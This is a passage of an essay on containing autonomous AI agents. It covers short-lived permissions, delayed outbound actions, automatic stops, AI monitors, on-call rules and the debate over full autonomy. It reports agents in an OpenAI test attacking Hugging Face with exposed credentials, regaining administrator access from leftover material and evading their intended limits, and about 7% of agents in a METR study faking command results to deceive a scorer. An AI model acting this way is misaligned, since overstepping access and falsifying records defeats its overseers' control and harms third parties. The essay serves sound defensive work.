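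Some agents left the board after recognising that the others were attacking a real company, and one exchange ended with an agent rejecting a plan to email the owner of a dataset. These refusals are encouraging, but the attack went ahead without those agents. A group of agents can therefore be less safe than most of its members would be alone.

### Too fast for the people on call

Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents posted nearly ten messages or files a minute. Reading them all, at five seconds each, would have taken a person about 97 hours and would not have shown what the agents were doing elsewhere.

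At both AISI and OpenAI, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, rather than from slow reading. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' activity and about an hour to contain it. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, but started shutting down the test within a day of the alert on 19 July. An employer will therefore usually gain more from an earlier alert than from a faster response by an engineer.

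Earlier alerts don't help when the damage takes only minutes, as with the update that charges customers twice. Safeguards against that kind of fault have to work before anyone responds.

### Permissions that run out

One such safeguard is to give the agent less access for less time. The engineer could let it change the payment settings for ten minutes whenever it has a specific repair to make, rather than all night. Three repairs would then take 30 minutes of access instead of 540. As with the agent's other limits, separate software has to control the access, or the agent could renew it.

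Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a digital identity for agents that includes such limits. A cryptographic credential would tie each agent to a responsible human and state what it may do and until when. Other systems could then reject requests that exceed the agent's permissions, budget or time. The design has mathematical proofs but no record in everyday use, and it provides no way to judge whether an action within the limits is a good idea.

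In one part of the Hugging Face attack, agents used login credentials that the company's users had left exposed on the internet. Those credentials would have been useless if they had already expired.

Time limits also need to cover whatever an agent creates. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems, and AISI's agents left accounts that others could reuse. At eight in the morning, the shop should delete every account, key and scheduled job that its agent created overnight, unless the engineer decides to keep it.

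A short time limit on an agent's permissions can do harm if it runs out in the middle of a repair. The agent could have ten minutes to make a change but an hour to undo it, so that it can still reverse a repair it didn't finish.

### Undoing the damage

Changes to an organisation's own systems are the easiest to reverse. After the July incident, OpenAI could rebuild the cluster of computers its agents had taken over. It could also close the NanoGPT submission, but it couldn't make the other entrants forget what they had read. The shop could likewise restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but it couldn't make the list private again if the agent published it.

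The agent should therefore have more freedom with changes inside the shop than with anything that leaves it, such as emails, payments and public posts. The employer can delay many of these so there is time to cancel them. If the agent's emails wait in a queue until eight, the engineer can delete a bad one before it goes out. Urgent messages can't wait, but she can write the most likely ones beforehand, such as a notice that the checkout is closed.

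### Automatic stops and people on call

The simplest automatic stop is a limit on time, attempts or spending. It requires no judgement about what the agent is doing, and it addresses the most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' collection. One of their survey participants already limits time and repeated attempts. But such a limit won't stop an agent that does something harmful quickly and cheaply.

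More ambitious ways to stop an agent depend on monitors, which are AI systems that read the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the July tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved them, so they may do worse on a new kind of failure.

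The records that a monitor reads can also be false. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied had faked the recorded results of some of their commands. They did so only in small trials, to deceive the scoring program, and made little effort to hide their reasoning. Still, a monitor, like the engineer, needs a record that the agent can't alter.

Stopping an agent has to stop everything it has started. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. For the shop, stopping the agent must also stop any other agents it has delegated work to.

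OpenAI has also changed the rules for its on-call staff. The most severe alerts now reach someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a big improvement when the person on call is unsure, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The company is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds, and on clearer rules for who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

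Thirty minutes would be too long to wait when the shop is charging customers twice, so the checkout still has to close automatically. For slower faults, the engineer needs her employer's written support for stopping the agent when in doubt. If she has to justify every lost hour of sales, she may let a suspicious repair continue, as OpenAI's staff did with the test.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

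Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents later attacked, argued against full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI systems by how much control people give up, starting with models that have no influence on what a program does next. They call only the highest level fully autonomous, where a model can write and run its own code without limits set by people.

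Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as agents become more autonomous, and that the benefits of full autonomy don't justify its risks. An agent acts on its own mistakes and can repeat them across many systems before anyone notices, whereas a mistake in a text does harm only if someone acts on it. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was wrong. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend agents that leave some control with people.

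The events of 2026 support part of their argument. OpenAI intended its agents to have limits, but the agents got past them, so an agent designed to be only partly autonomous may become much more autonomous in practice.

The best reply is that people who are nominally in control often don't stop the agents. People at OpenAI saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the agents carried on. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action still approved 40% of those that went beyond the assistant's task. Keeping a person in the loop may add little safety if that person is tired and approves nearly everything. Limits enforced by software aren't weakened by fatigue and can take effect within seconds.

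This reply is convincing against a rule that a human must approve or watch every action. It is much weaker against what Mitchell and her colleagues oppose, because people still set the limits that software enforces. The shop needs an agent that can work for nine hours without the engineer, but not one that can remove its own restrictions.

It is less certain that such limits will hold. Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the argument against full autonomy also applies to giving a highly capable agent broad access overnight, even with strict instructions.
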